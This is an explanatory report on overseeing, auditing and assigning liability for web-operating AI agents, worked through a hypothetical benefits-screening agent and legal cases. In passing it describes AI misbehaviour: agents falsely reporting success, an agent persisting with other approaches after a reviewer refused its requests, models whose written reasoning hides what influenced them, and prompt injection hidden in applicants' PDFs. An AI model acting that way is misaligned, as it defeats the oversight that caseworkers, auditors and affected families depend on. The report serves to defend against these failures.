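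This also requires the agency to mix some files that the agent marked "eligible" into the queue. If the queue contains only files marked "ineligible", every caseworker knows the agent's answer before opening one.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). The policies expect people to notice when an algorithm is wrong and override it, but Green argues that people generally can't. He also argues that the policies can do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system and deflect criticism of it.

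A city council might reject the agent if it learns that more than one in five of the agent's "ineligible" marks are wrong. It might approve the agent if the agency adds that a caseworker reviews every such mark, but reviewers who catch 60% of the 270 errors would still leave 108 eligible households without the benefit. The promise of review also reduces the pressure on the supplier to improve the agent. If the supplier halved the errors to 135, the same reviewers would leave 54 eligible households without the benefit, as many as if they caught 80% of the original 270.

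Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan.

The main reply is that review has purposes besides catching errors. The argument from dignity is that a tenant who may lose their home has an interest in having another person consider their circumstances, even if that person is no more accurate than the agent. Review also makes the decision easier to contest, because a caseworker who has read the file can explain which payslip caused the refusal and listen to an objection. And it gives the tenant someone who is responsible for the decision and has to justify it.

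Dignity and contestability are good reasons to involve a person, but they don't justify a token review. A caseworker who clicks "Confirm" without opening the file hasn't considered the tenant's circumstances and can't explain the result. These reasons also don't show that review has to come before the decision. A prompt hearing on request could serve both aims, perhaps better than a check the tenant never learns about, but many wrongly refused people won't ask for one.

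Green's objection and the reply are therefore largely compatible. The agency can keep human review for the tenant's sake, but it shouldn't count the review as protection against errors until it has measured how many errors caseworkers catch.

### Reviewing fewer files

Reviewing only the 1,220 "ineligible" marks cuts the caseload by 88%. How much it helps the 270 eligible households among them depends on the catch rate:

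| Study | Share caught | Wrong refusals corrected | Eligible households still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | 14% | 37 | 233 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 39% | 106 | 164 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, wrong answers from a browser agent | 54% | 146 | 124 |
| Yan, unrequested actions | 60% | 162 | 108 |

The smaller caseload might raise the catch rate. An office that reviews five files a day can spend eight times as long on each as an office that reviews 40. If reviewers caught 60% of errors when they had time to be thorough and 40% when they were hurried, 162 eligible households would still be refused under a review of every file, compared with 108 under a review of only the "ineligible" marks. Reviewing every file can therefore protect fewer applicants, unless the agency also hires more people.

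The next table compares the arrangements at a constant catch rate of 60%. For referral, it assumes that the agent passes 1,000 files to caseworkers and that these files contain half of the agent's errors.

| Arrangement | Files read a year | Wrong refusals left (of 270) | Wrong approvals left (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file | 10,000 | 108 | 20 |
| "Ineligible" marks only | 1,220 | 108 | 50 |
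| Uncertain files only | 1,000 | 189 | 35 |
| Random sample of all files | 300 | about 265 | about 49 |
| Monitoring with power to stop | None routinely | 270 until someone intervenes | 50 until someone intervenes |

Referral is meant to send the hard files to human reviewers, but it works only if the system can identify which files are hard. The agents in *DMAIC-Bench* were very bad at diverting cases they shouldn't process. It's safer to refer files based on facts that ordinary software can check, such as irregular income, a recent correction or disagreement between two runs of the agent. Even so, an agent that confidently misreads a simple payslip would not trigger a referral.

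Monitoring is better at catching sudden changes. Suppose an update to the portal causes the agent to misread weekly payslips and wrongly flag four extra households a day. The supervisor would see about nine flags instead of five, which happens by chance on roughly one day in 20. After a working week, the total would be about 44 instead of 24, too many to be plausibly due to chance. By then, 20 more households would have been wrongly flagged. If flags take effect only after a week, staff can still correct them.

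Reviewers need to be able to stop an agent's whole run as well as refuse individual requests. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent kept trying other approaches. Watching an agent continuously is also tiring. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that human oversight helped web agents avoid manipulative pages but took mental effort, and that participants alternated between reacting to problems and passively accepting what the agent did.

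Monitoring can't reveal errors that were there from the start. The agent's original 270 wrong refusals arrive at about one a day, so they are already part of what the supervisor considers normal.

### How much can a random sample prove?

If caseworkers review only "ineligible" marks, the 50 wrong approvals lie among 8,780 files that nobody reads. A random sample of 300 of those files would contain about 1.7 wrong approvals on average, and none about 18% of the time, so sampling is a poor way to correct individual files. It is useful for estimating the error rate and finding kinds of error that nobody anticipated.

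If an agency checks 299 randomly chosen approvals and finds no errors, it can claim at 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its approvals are wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, each approval checked would be correct with a probability of 0.99, and n in a row would all be correct with a probability of 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the agency would need to check 2,995 approvals without finding an error.

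The housing-benefit agent's true error rate among approvals is 0.57%, so the claim would be correct. But more than four in five samples of 299 files would contain at least one error, and the agency could not make the claim from those samples. It would need 473 files with no more than one error, or 628 with no more than two. It has to choose the sample size in advance, because adding files until the result looks good invalidates the stated confidence.

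The calculation also assumes that the checkers find every error in the sample. If they find only 60% of errors, the agency needs 498 files with no detected errors to support the same claim. Two people should therefore check each sampled file separately, with more time than an ordinary review allows.

The error rate can also be low overall but high in one group. If a tenth of the approved households are paid weekly, a sample of 299 contains about 30 of them. If none of those 30 files has an error, the sample shows only that the error rate for weekly-paid households is below about 10%.

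### Supervising the process

A caseworker who reviews one file at a time may never notice a pattern. Suppose 100 of the 270 wrong refusals affect weekly-paid households, and four caseworkers share the reviews. Each would see about one such file every two weeks, and might correct it without realising that colleagues were correcting the same mistake. Someone who examined all the refusals together could find the cause and fix it for later applicants.

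Baum, Kiener and colleagues generalize this idea in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). They argue that approving an agent's actions one by one defeats the purpose of having an agent, while looking only at overall results may reveal harm too late. They conclude that people should exercise much of their control before the agent acts, which they call anticipatory oversight, as a complement to intervening while it works.

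The person in charge first writes a document setting out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should take into account, and when it must hand over to a human. For the housing-benefit agent, they might write that a missing payslip is not evidence of high income, that the agent may never close a claim, and that any file with conflicting documents goes to a caseworker. The technical controls have to enforce these terms. Staff then inspect what the agent did over many cases, revise the document and repeat the process.

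The main example is an agent that manages a professor's calendar. It has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The professor discovers the problem only by reading the refusals together, and can then tell the agent that supervising students takes priority.

Some practical evidence supports focusing human review on plans and draft rules. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than errors. Still, people seem more willing to disagree when they have something substantial to judge, and a draft rule on weekly pay gives a supervisor more to judge than a request to click "Save".

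Baum and colleagues acknowledge that documents and inspections can create an illusion of control, so Green's objection also applies to this approach. They also say that an organisation should put off using an agent that can't meet the conditions for such oversight. Their account covers one person supervising an agent, and they leave its extension to institutions, such as a benefits agency, for later work.

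The more serious objection is that correcting the process protects future applicants but doesn't change decisions that have already taken effect. If staff discover the weekly-pay error in June and correct the rule, a family that the agent wrongly refused in March is still without the benefit. Under anticipatory oversight, someone owes that family an explanation even if nobody was careless, but Baum and colleagues leave open whether the family should be compensated. They add that people can contest a result only if the institution gives them the standing and resources to do so.

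The agency could partly meet this objection by reopening every earlier refusal of a weekly-paid household as soon as it finds the pattern, without waiting for complaints. That would reach up to 100 families. The other 170 wrong refusals may have unrelated causes, such as a blurred scan in one case and a misread date in another, and no study of patterns would find them. Those families depend on a caseworker reading their file or on an appeal.

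## What must be recorded so that an agent's actions can be audited?

Suppose a family appeals against a refusal of housing benefit. The only relevant line in the portal's log records that caseworker A. Lund set file 4127 to "ineligible" at 10:40 on 3 March. But Lund had given the web-operating agent her password, and it made the entry while she was on the phone. The portal identifies users by their logins, so it recorded the agent's entry as hers.

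Members of the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for logging in to websites, report that insurers' AI agents have decided claims while signed in as human adjusters. The foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) calls this kind of password sharing widespread. If such an agent does something unauthorised, an investigator can't tell from the logs whether the agent or the employee did it. An employee could also blame the agent for her own mistake.

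An audit trail is a time-stamped record that lets a third party reconstruct who or what took each action, and based on what information. Lund's log line does not allow this, because it names the wrong actor and contains nothing about the payslips.

### Giving the agent its own identity

The simplest remedy is to give the agent its own account. The agency creates a portal user called "housing-agent-1", makes a named employee responsible for it, and gives it a password that no employee uses. This works even in an old portal that supports only usernames and passwords.

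Unlike an account name, a delegated credential can show who gave the agent its task. The agency's login system issues the agent a token, a small signed file that identifies the agent, the person or office it works for, what the agent may do, and when the permission expires. The OpenID Foundation wants every log entry to show the link between the agent and whoever it acts for. It also recommends that most tokens expire within minutes. Its members have seen agents use tokens that last four months, which makes them effectively permanent.

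The account name can also stay the same while the agent behind it changes, for example when a supplier replaces the model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) therefore proposes tying a short-lived identity to the agent's current code and model, and checking that identity at every critical operation. For the housing-benefit agent, the critical operation would be clicking "Save".

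Outside websites need another way to recognise an agent. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on signed requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how these work:

1. The company behind the agent creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.
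2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address.
3. The website gets the public key from that address and uses it to check the signature.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. The draft also leaves delegation out of its scope. A landlord register could therefore record that a certain company's agent had visited, but not that the agent was working for the housing-benefit agency.

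The IETF document is still a working draft, and few agents sign their requests consistently. Meta's Muse agent began signing around 12 October, but few of its requests carry a signature (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*). An OpenAI agent signs when it works from the cloud but not when it uses the customer's own computer (Maynard, *Des agents silencieux sont déjà présents sur votre site*). In November, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity proposed a framework that would link an agent to the person behind it, but they were still forming a working group (Biometric Update, *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*).

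In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to link an agent's action to a person's authorisation (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). NIST is starting with agents inside organisations and has left external agents from untrusted sources for later.

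NIST received more than 600 responses and published ten principles in October. These include a distinct identity for each agent and a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledged that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. NIST hasn't yet published its practical guide. The housing-benefit agency can already create separate accounts and short-lived permissions, but it can't yet ask suppliers to meet a finished standard for agent identity.

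### The contents of a sufficient record

To explain an agent's mark, the agency needs more than the agent's identity. For each file, it should keep:

- the task and authority, including who assigned the file, what the agent was allowed to do and which version of the benefit rules applied
- the exact versions of the model, the prompt and the surrounding software
- each page as the model received it
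- each action and its result in the portal
- the documents the agent relied on, and where it found each figure
- each approval, including what the approver had on the screen
- each override, including the old value, the new value and the reason

Inputs must be recorded as the model received them, because a screenshot may not show everything the model read. If the model also received the text of a PDF, an applicant could have hidden an instruction in the PDF in white letters. The agent's software may also shrink an image before passing it to the model, so a sharp screenshot in the archive might not show why the model misread a number.

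The record should also distinguish a check that found no problem from one that never took place. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does something similar for website accessibility, assigning one agent to each requirement and recording the agent's actions and evidence. The housing-benefit agency could keep separate entries for identity, tenancy and income, each marked "passed", "failed" or "not checked". Otherwise, an auditor couldn't tell whether the tenancy agreement was in order or the agent had skipped it.

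A well-organised record can still contain wrong conclusions. The accessibility agents found 67 of the 78 problems in the expert audits used for comparison, but only 56% of the problems they reported matched those audits. Mishra and colleagues have not yet tested whether the records help human auditors.

The software between the model and the portal should write the log, because agents sometimes report a success that didn't happen. To make later changes visible, the software can attach a code to each entry:

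c_k = H(entry k, c_{k−1})

The hash function H turns any text into a short code, and in practice a change to the text produces a different code. Each code also depends on the one before it. If someone edits entry 3, its code no longer matches. An administrator who controls the whole log could hide the edit by recalculating the codes from entry 3 onward. The agency can guard against this by sending the latest code to an outside body every day.

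### Tracing a wrong mark

The table shows a hypothetical record for file 4127 at an agency that has fixed its login problem. A language model reads the documents, ordinary code applies the income limit, and a caseworker approves the mark. The household's three payslips actually show 2,310, 2,310 and 2,490.

| Time | Who or what | Action and result | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Assignment program | Gives file 4127 to housing-agent-1 for screening | Permissions, expiry time, rule version, model and prompt versions |
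| 09:14:31 | housing-agent-1 | Opens the payslips | The PDF's hash, and the images and text sent to the model |
| 09:14:40 | housing-agent-1 | Enters incomes of 2,910, 2,310 and 2,490 | Image of each figure on the payslips |
| 09:14:41 | Calculation program | Finds an average of 2,570, above the limit of 2,400 | Inputs, result, program version |
| 09:14:52 | housing-agent-1 | Proposes "ineligible" because income is too high | Proposed mark and reason |
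| 10:40:01 | A. Lund | Opens the proposal | Copy of the approval screen |
| 10:40:10 | A. Lund | Approves without opening the payslips | Approval and list of documents opened |
| 10:40:11 | housing-agent-1 | Clicks "Save" | Portal's response and the stored mark |

An auditor can work backwards from the wrong mark. The portal stored the mark Lund approved, so the error occurred before saving. The program applied the correct limit and correctly averaged the figures it received, but the agent had entered the first figure as 2,910 when the image shows 2,310. Lund then approved the mark after nine seconds without checking the payslips.

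Other causes would leave different traces. If the agency had forgotten to update the income limit, the recorded rule version would be out of date. If the applicant's PDF contained a hidden instruction, the auditor could find it in the text sent to the model.

The auditor can also search for other files with the same model version and payslip layout. If the agent often misreads a 3 as a 9 on one payroll company's payslips, this search will find the other refusals that the agency should reopen.

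Lund's approval is weak evidence that she checked the decision. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports that NIST warned in August that frequent approval requests can undermine accountability and non-repudiation, the ability to prove that someone authorised an action. A record of which documents Lund opened makes her approval easier to interpret. By keeping it, the agency also monitors her work, so it should tell staff what it collects and why.

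### Which records does the law require?

Several laws already require logs or records, but they serve different purposes and none mentions web-operating agents.

| Rule | Main purpose | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Monitoring high-risk systems | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| FDA's 21 CFR Part 11 | Making electronic records and signatures as trustworthy as paper ones | As long as the underlying record |
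| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Preserving broker-dealers' business records | Three or six years for most records |
| Regulation B | Showing how lenders treated applicants | 25 months after the decision notice for consumer credit |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs they control. For benefits systems, these duties start on 2 December 2027, along with the oversight rules.

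Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. For a benefits system, it doesn't explicitly require the log to include an image of the payslip or the exact prompt. The agency may also control only some of the records, because it can log what happens in its portal while the model's supplier holds details of the model and its hidden instructions. The agency's contract with the supplier should therefore give it access to those details.

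Six months may also be too short. A family that discovers the payslip error nine months after the refusal might find that the agency has deleted the evidence. The Act requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose and sets six months only as the minimum, so the agency should keep the records at least until the time allowed for appeals has passed.

The European logging standards were still drafts in April 2026, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The paper concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. For example, an agent that remembers earlier applications might gradually become stricter with new ones. The agency can reduce this risk by starting a new session for each file and fixing the model version.

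The FDA issued **21 CFR Part 11** in 1997 for electronic records that its other regulations require, such as an IRB's records of a drug trial. The rule requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that independently records when operators create, change or delete a record. Changes must not hide the earlier contents. In 2003, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing parts of the rule, including the audit trail requirement, though other regulations may still require such records.

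This audit trail covers changes to records, not everything an agent reads. In the simple housing-benefit file, it would capture one of the 18 actions, a save. If an agent screening a drug-trial protocol skipped the consent form and then entered "complete", the trail would show the entry but not the skipped form.

Each electronic signature under Part 11 must belong to one individual, and only that person may use it. An agent can therefore prepare an approval document, but the IRB member has to sign it, and the agent can't do so with the member's name and password. The rule can establish who signed but not how carefully they read the protocol.

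Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets broker-dealers store electronic records either in an unalterable format or with a complete audit trail from which they can recreate the original. The trail must identify the individual who created or changed the record "if applicable". If an agent made the change, the trail might therefore not show what made it, unless the firm chose to record the agent's identity. The rule also applies to specified types of business record, which may not include every page an agent viewed before a trade.

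Regulation B fits screening better because it requires lenders to keep the application and the written or recorded information they used to evaluate it. If an agent checked an applicant's employer on a public website, the lender should save the relevant page and not just its web address, since the page might change within a year.

### The agent's own explanation

The reason in file 4127 is reliable because ordinary code compared the income with the limit, whereas a language model's explanation of its own choice may be unreliable.

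Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Similarly, an applicant's nationality might influence a housing-benefit agent's decision while its written reasoning covers only income.

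Those models are now old, but newer ones aren't necessarily more open, as OpenAI found with Astra. Suppliers may also give customers only a summary of the reasoning.

The agency should still keep whatever reasoning it receives. If the agent wrote that it was following an instruction in the payslip, the auditor would know where to look. But a sensible explanation can't rule out another cause for the agent's action. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop also wanted better monitoring of an AI system's internal reasoning and execution, because ordinary security tools may miss problems there.

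### Repeating the run

The same workshop found that AI incidents are hard to reproduce because a system may give different outputs under similar conditions. Rerunning the agent on file 4127 in the live portal is an especially poor test, since the page, the rules or the model may have changed. It's better to give the stored images and text to the original model version, but this is impossible if the supplier has withdrawn that version.

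Even an exact replay may not reproduce the original error. If the model misreads the payslip 5% of the time, it has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of reading it correctly in 20 replays in a row, so 20 correct answers wouldn't show that the original error came from somewhere else. The log recorded at the time is better evidence of what happened, and replays mainly help to estimate how often it might happen again.

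### Keeping enough without keeping everything

The agency could afford to save a screenshot for every action. At half a megabyte each, 180,000 screenshots a year would take up about 90 gigabytes. Privacy is a harder problem than storage, because the screenshots would contain identity cards, medical letters, bank details and perhaps the names of other applicants in the queue. The GDPR requires the agency to collect no more personal data than it needs and to delete that data when it no longer needs it.

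The agency can reduce duplication by storing each document once in the case file and putting only its hash in the log. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that the document hasn't changed, but can't recover a deleted document from it. For the income check, the log could include small images of the three payslip amounts instead of full pages.

If the error came from a hidden sentence elsewhere on the page, the cropped images wouldn't show it. The agency could therefore keep the full input under strict access controls until the time for appeals has passed, and keep only the shorter log after that. If a family appeals, the agency should suspend deletion for that file.

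### Who audits, and what can they test?

Internal auditors can usually get the most detail, including staff records and closed files, and they know the benefit rules. But they may depend on the managers who bought the agent, so they should be able to report problems to someone outside that chain of command.

Regulators have legal powers that outsiders lack. Under the AI Act, a competent authority can ask a provider for the logs that the provider controls. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask for the system's documentation, and can request a technical test if the documentation isn't enough to determine whether there was a breach. FDA inspectors can review and copy the audit trails that Part 11 requires.

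Independent auditors can bring technical skills that an agency lacks, and they may look for different problems, as Transluce did when it investigated OpenAI's agents. But a contract that gives them only selected logs limits what they can find.

All three can test the agent in a copy of the portal. An auditor could test whether pay frequency affects the agent's decisions by creating 200 pairs of eligible applications that differ only in whether the applicant is paid weekly or monthly. If the agent marked 12 weekly-paid applicants "ineligible" but only two monthly-paid ones, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, whatever reasons the agent gave. The auditor could also plant hidden instructions, remove required documents or add files with known errors.

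The log also needs testing. The auditor can change an entry in a copy and check whether the hash codes expose the change. They can also compare the agent's log with the web server's record of requests. A request that appears only in the server's record points to an action that the agent's log missed. The comparison should include failed requests and pages the agent only read, because the Medicare agent caused harm without saving anything through an ordinary form.

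## Who answers for a wrong action?

In file 4127, the agent misread a payslip of 2,310 as 2,910, and the caseworker, A. Lund, approved the resulting "ineligible" mark in nine seconds without opening the payslips. Suppose the portal then sent a refusal, and the family won its appeal four months later. By then the family would have missed 1,200 in benefit, at 300 a month, and spent 900 on moving because it couldn't pay the rent.

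The 1,200 is easier to recover than the 900. In an appeal, the family only has to show that it qualifies, regardless of whether the error came from a person, the agent or a supplier. The agency made the determination, so the agency has to correct it and pay the arrears. To recover the 900, the family normally has to show that someone breached a duty and that the breach caused the loss.

### Five possible defendants

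Assume that the agency is in the EU and that separate companies developed the language model, built the agent and own the portal.

| Who | Main duty | Owed to | What someone would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model and explain its limits to companies that build on it | Regulators and the agent provider | That it left out a weakness it should have described, such as misreading small digits |
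| Agent provider | Design, test and document the agent for its intended purpose | Regulators, and the agency under their contract | That the agent fell short of the law or the contract, for example because nobody tested it on payslips |
| Agency | Apply benefit law correctly, keep personal data accurate, organise real oversight | The family and regulators | In an appeal, only that the family qualifies; for compensation, a breach, a loss and a link between them |
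| Lund | Do her job with reasonable care | Mainly the agency | That she had the time, information and authority to catch the error |
| Portal's owner | Store marks correctly and keep data secure | Mainly the agency, under their contract | That the portal changed a mark or sent a letter it shouldn't have |

The portal's owner is probably not at fault, because the portal stored the mark that Lund approved. The model developer has the least direct connection to the family. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the system are regulated separately, and their providers have different duties. Misreading one payslip doesn't obviously make a model faulty if it reads most of them correctly.

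The AI Act lets the family complain to a regulator and ask the agency to explain the AI's part in the decision, but it doesn't create a right to compensation. Fines under the Act don't go to the family. Each EU country decides how far it can fine its own public authorities.

The GDPR is more useful to the family because Article 82 gives people a right to compensation from organisations that break its rules. An income of 2,910 is inaccurate personal data, and if Lund's approval was only a formality, the refusal may also breach Article 22. The family must prove an actual loss because the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach alone isn't enough (case C-300/21). In 2024, the Court held that an organisation can't escape liability merely by showing that an employee ignored its instructions (case C-741/21), so the agency can't defend itself just by blaming Lund.

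National law may offer another route to compensation. In Germany, for example, the state normally pays when an official negligently breaches a duty to a member of the public. It can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A family that carelessly failed to appeal could lose its claim.

### When the agency becomes the provider

The agency can also take on the agent provider's duties under the AI Act. Article 25 treats a deployer as the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

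- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose a company sells a general browser agent for office work and consistently excludes benefits decisions from its intended uses. If the agency writes a prompt telling the agent to mark applicants "eligible" or "ineligible", the third situation probably applies, even though nobody at the agency has changed the model. From December 2027, the agency would have to manage the system's risks, prepare its technical documentation, assess whether it complies with the Act, and register it.

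The original company normally has to cooperate and give the new provider the information it needs. But it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. The agency could therefore have to give regulators a full technical file on software it can't inspect. If the company had marketed the agent for benefits work, it would find it much harder to pass the provider's role to the agency.

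Before buying an agent, the agency should therefore check how the company describes the agent's intended purpose, including in the terms of service, because an exclusion that is easy to miss there can cost the agency more than a higher purchase price would.

### Does product liability cover a refusal?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to older products, and it's less clear whether that directive covers standalone software. EU countries must write the new rules into national law, so the details vary by country.

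Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that its own update introduces. A model developer may be liable as the maker of a defective component.

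The directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the person doesn't use professionally. In file 4127, the family's 900 in moving costs is a purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover by itself. If the refusal caused a medically recognised depression, the directive could apply, but the family would still have to connect the illness to the agent's error.

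A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of the remaining cases by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for financial loss therefore still depend on the GDPR, contracts and 27 sets of national rules, under which the family may have to prove fault without special help.

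### "The AI did it by itself"

Air Canada tried a version of this defence in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024). Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot on the airline's website said customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page of the website, the airline gave no such refund after the trip. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew and applied for the reduced fare, but Air Canada refused.

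Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate, and that a customer didn't have to check one page of the site against another. It awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply, which ended the case.

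The reasoning is convincing, but the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot also differs from the housing-benefit agent because it only gave information, which Moffatt acted on by buying the tickets. The housing-benefit agent's mark can harm a family that never relied on anything the agent said.

California has put a similar principle into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. A Californian lender therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that its agent acted autonomously when it misread the bank statement.

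AB 316 removes only that defence. The borrower still has to show that the lender owed a duty and breached it, and the lender can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that someone else was partly at fault. These arguments can be quite strong when an agent does something nobody has seen before.

### Can the supplier be liable to applicants?

Mobley v. Workday tests whether people can sue the company that supplied the screening software as well as the organisation that used it. The dispute is about whether the supplier is the employer's "agent", which here has its legal meaning of a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf.

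Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. Chang writes in *Algorithm as Agent* that employers often rejected him within minutes, and frequently before anyone there had opened his file. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023, he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

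Workday argued that federal discrimination laws did not cover it because it was a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Those laws define an employer to include its agents, and the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday the traditional task of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. The judge found it irrelevant that software performed the task.

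The judge contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the program doesn't take part in deciding whom to hire. She also considered a vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so unless the vendor were liable, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

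By that test, the housing-benefit agent looks more like Workday's alleged tool than a spreadsheet. The split design complicates the comparison because ordinary code applies the agency's limit. But the agent still decides which figures count as income, and that decision caused the error in file 4127.

The 2024 order decided only that the case could continue. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and kept those based on disparate impact. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that disparate impact claims don't require proof of intent. In June 2026, she also allowed claims under California law. She read that law as making a vendor directly liable for its own part in the employer's activities, so the applicants don't have to establish the employers' liability first, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And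 Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

Proof is now the main difficulty. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the applicants want to sue as a class that could include millions. Workday replied in November that the applicants hadn't shown that Workday made hiring decisions for its customers, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report. Workday also said that most customers had never used one of the three features in dispute. The judge plans a hearing in March 2027.

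The applicants won't get Workday's bias-testing data. Maatman and colleagues report that in May 2026 another judge ruled that lawyer–client confidentiality protects the data because the company's lawyers had curated it. A benefits agency could face the same problem if it had to prove that its supplier knew about payslip errors, so it should run its own tests or require access to the supplier's results in the contract.

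### May an agent enter a site whose owner objects?

The housing-benefit agent may also visit websites that the agency doesn't own, such as a landlord register. Amazon v. Perplexity concerns a shopping agent in a similar position. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can look for goods on Amazon and buy them in the user's account. Amazon tried to block the assistant, demanded in writing that Perplexity stop, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US law against hacking) and its Californian equivalent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent.

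Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a precedent favorable to Amazon. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Facebook revoke a company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords. In March 2026, a district judge used similar reasoning to bar the assistant from Amazon until the case ended.

The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August, but it didn't decide whether a user's permission outweighs the owner's objection. It decided who was entering. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the steps:

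1. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon.
2. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions, and the assistant carries them out in the browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the court held that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. The law concerns access by a person, so the assistant can't be the one accessing the site. The court was also reluctant to extend an anti-hacking law, because a ruling for Amazon could have exposed ordinary users to criminal liability.

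Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which AI agents enter their secure systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September. Amazon then amended its lawsuit, claiming that evidence from Perplexity's servers contradicted what the company had told the appeals court, as Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). On 1 December, the district judge dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

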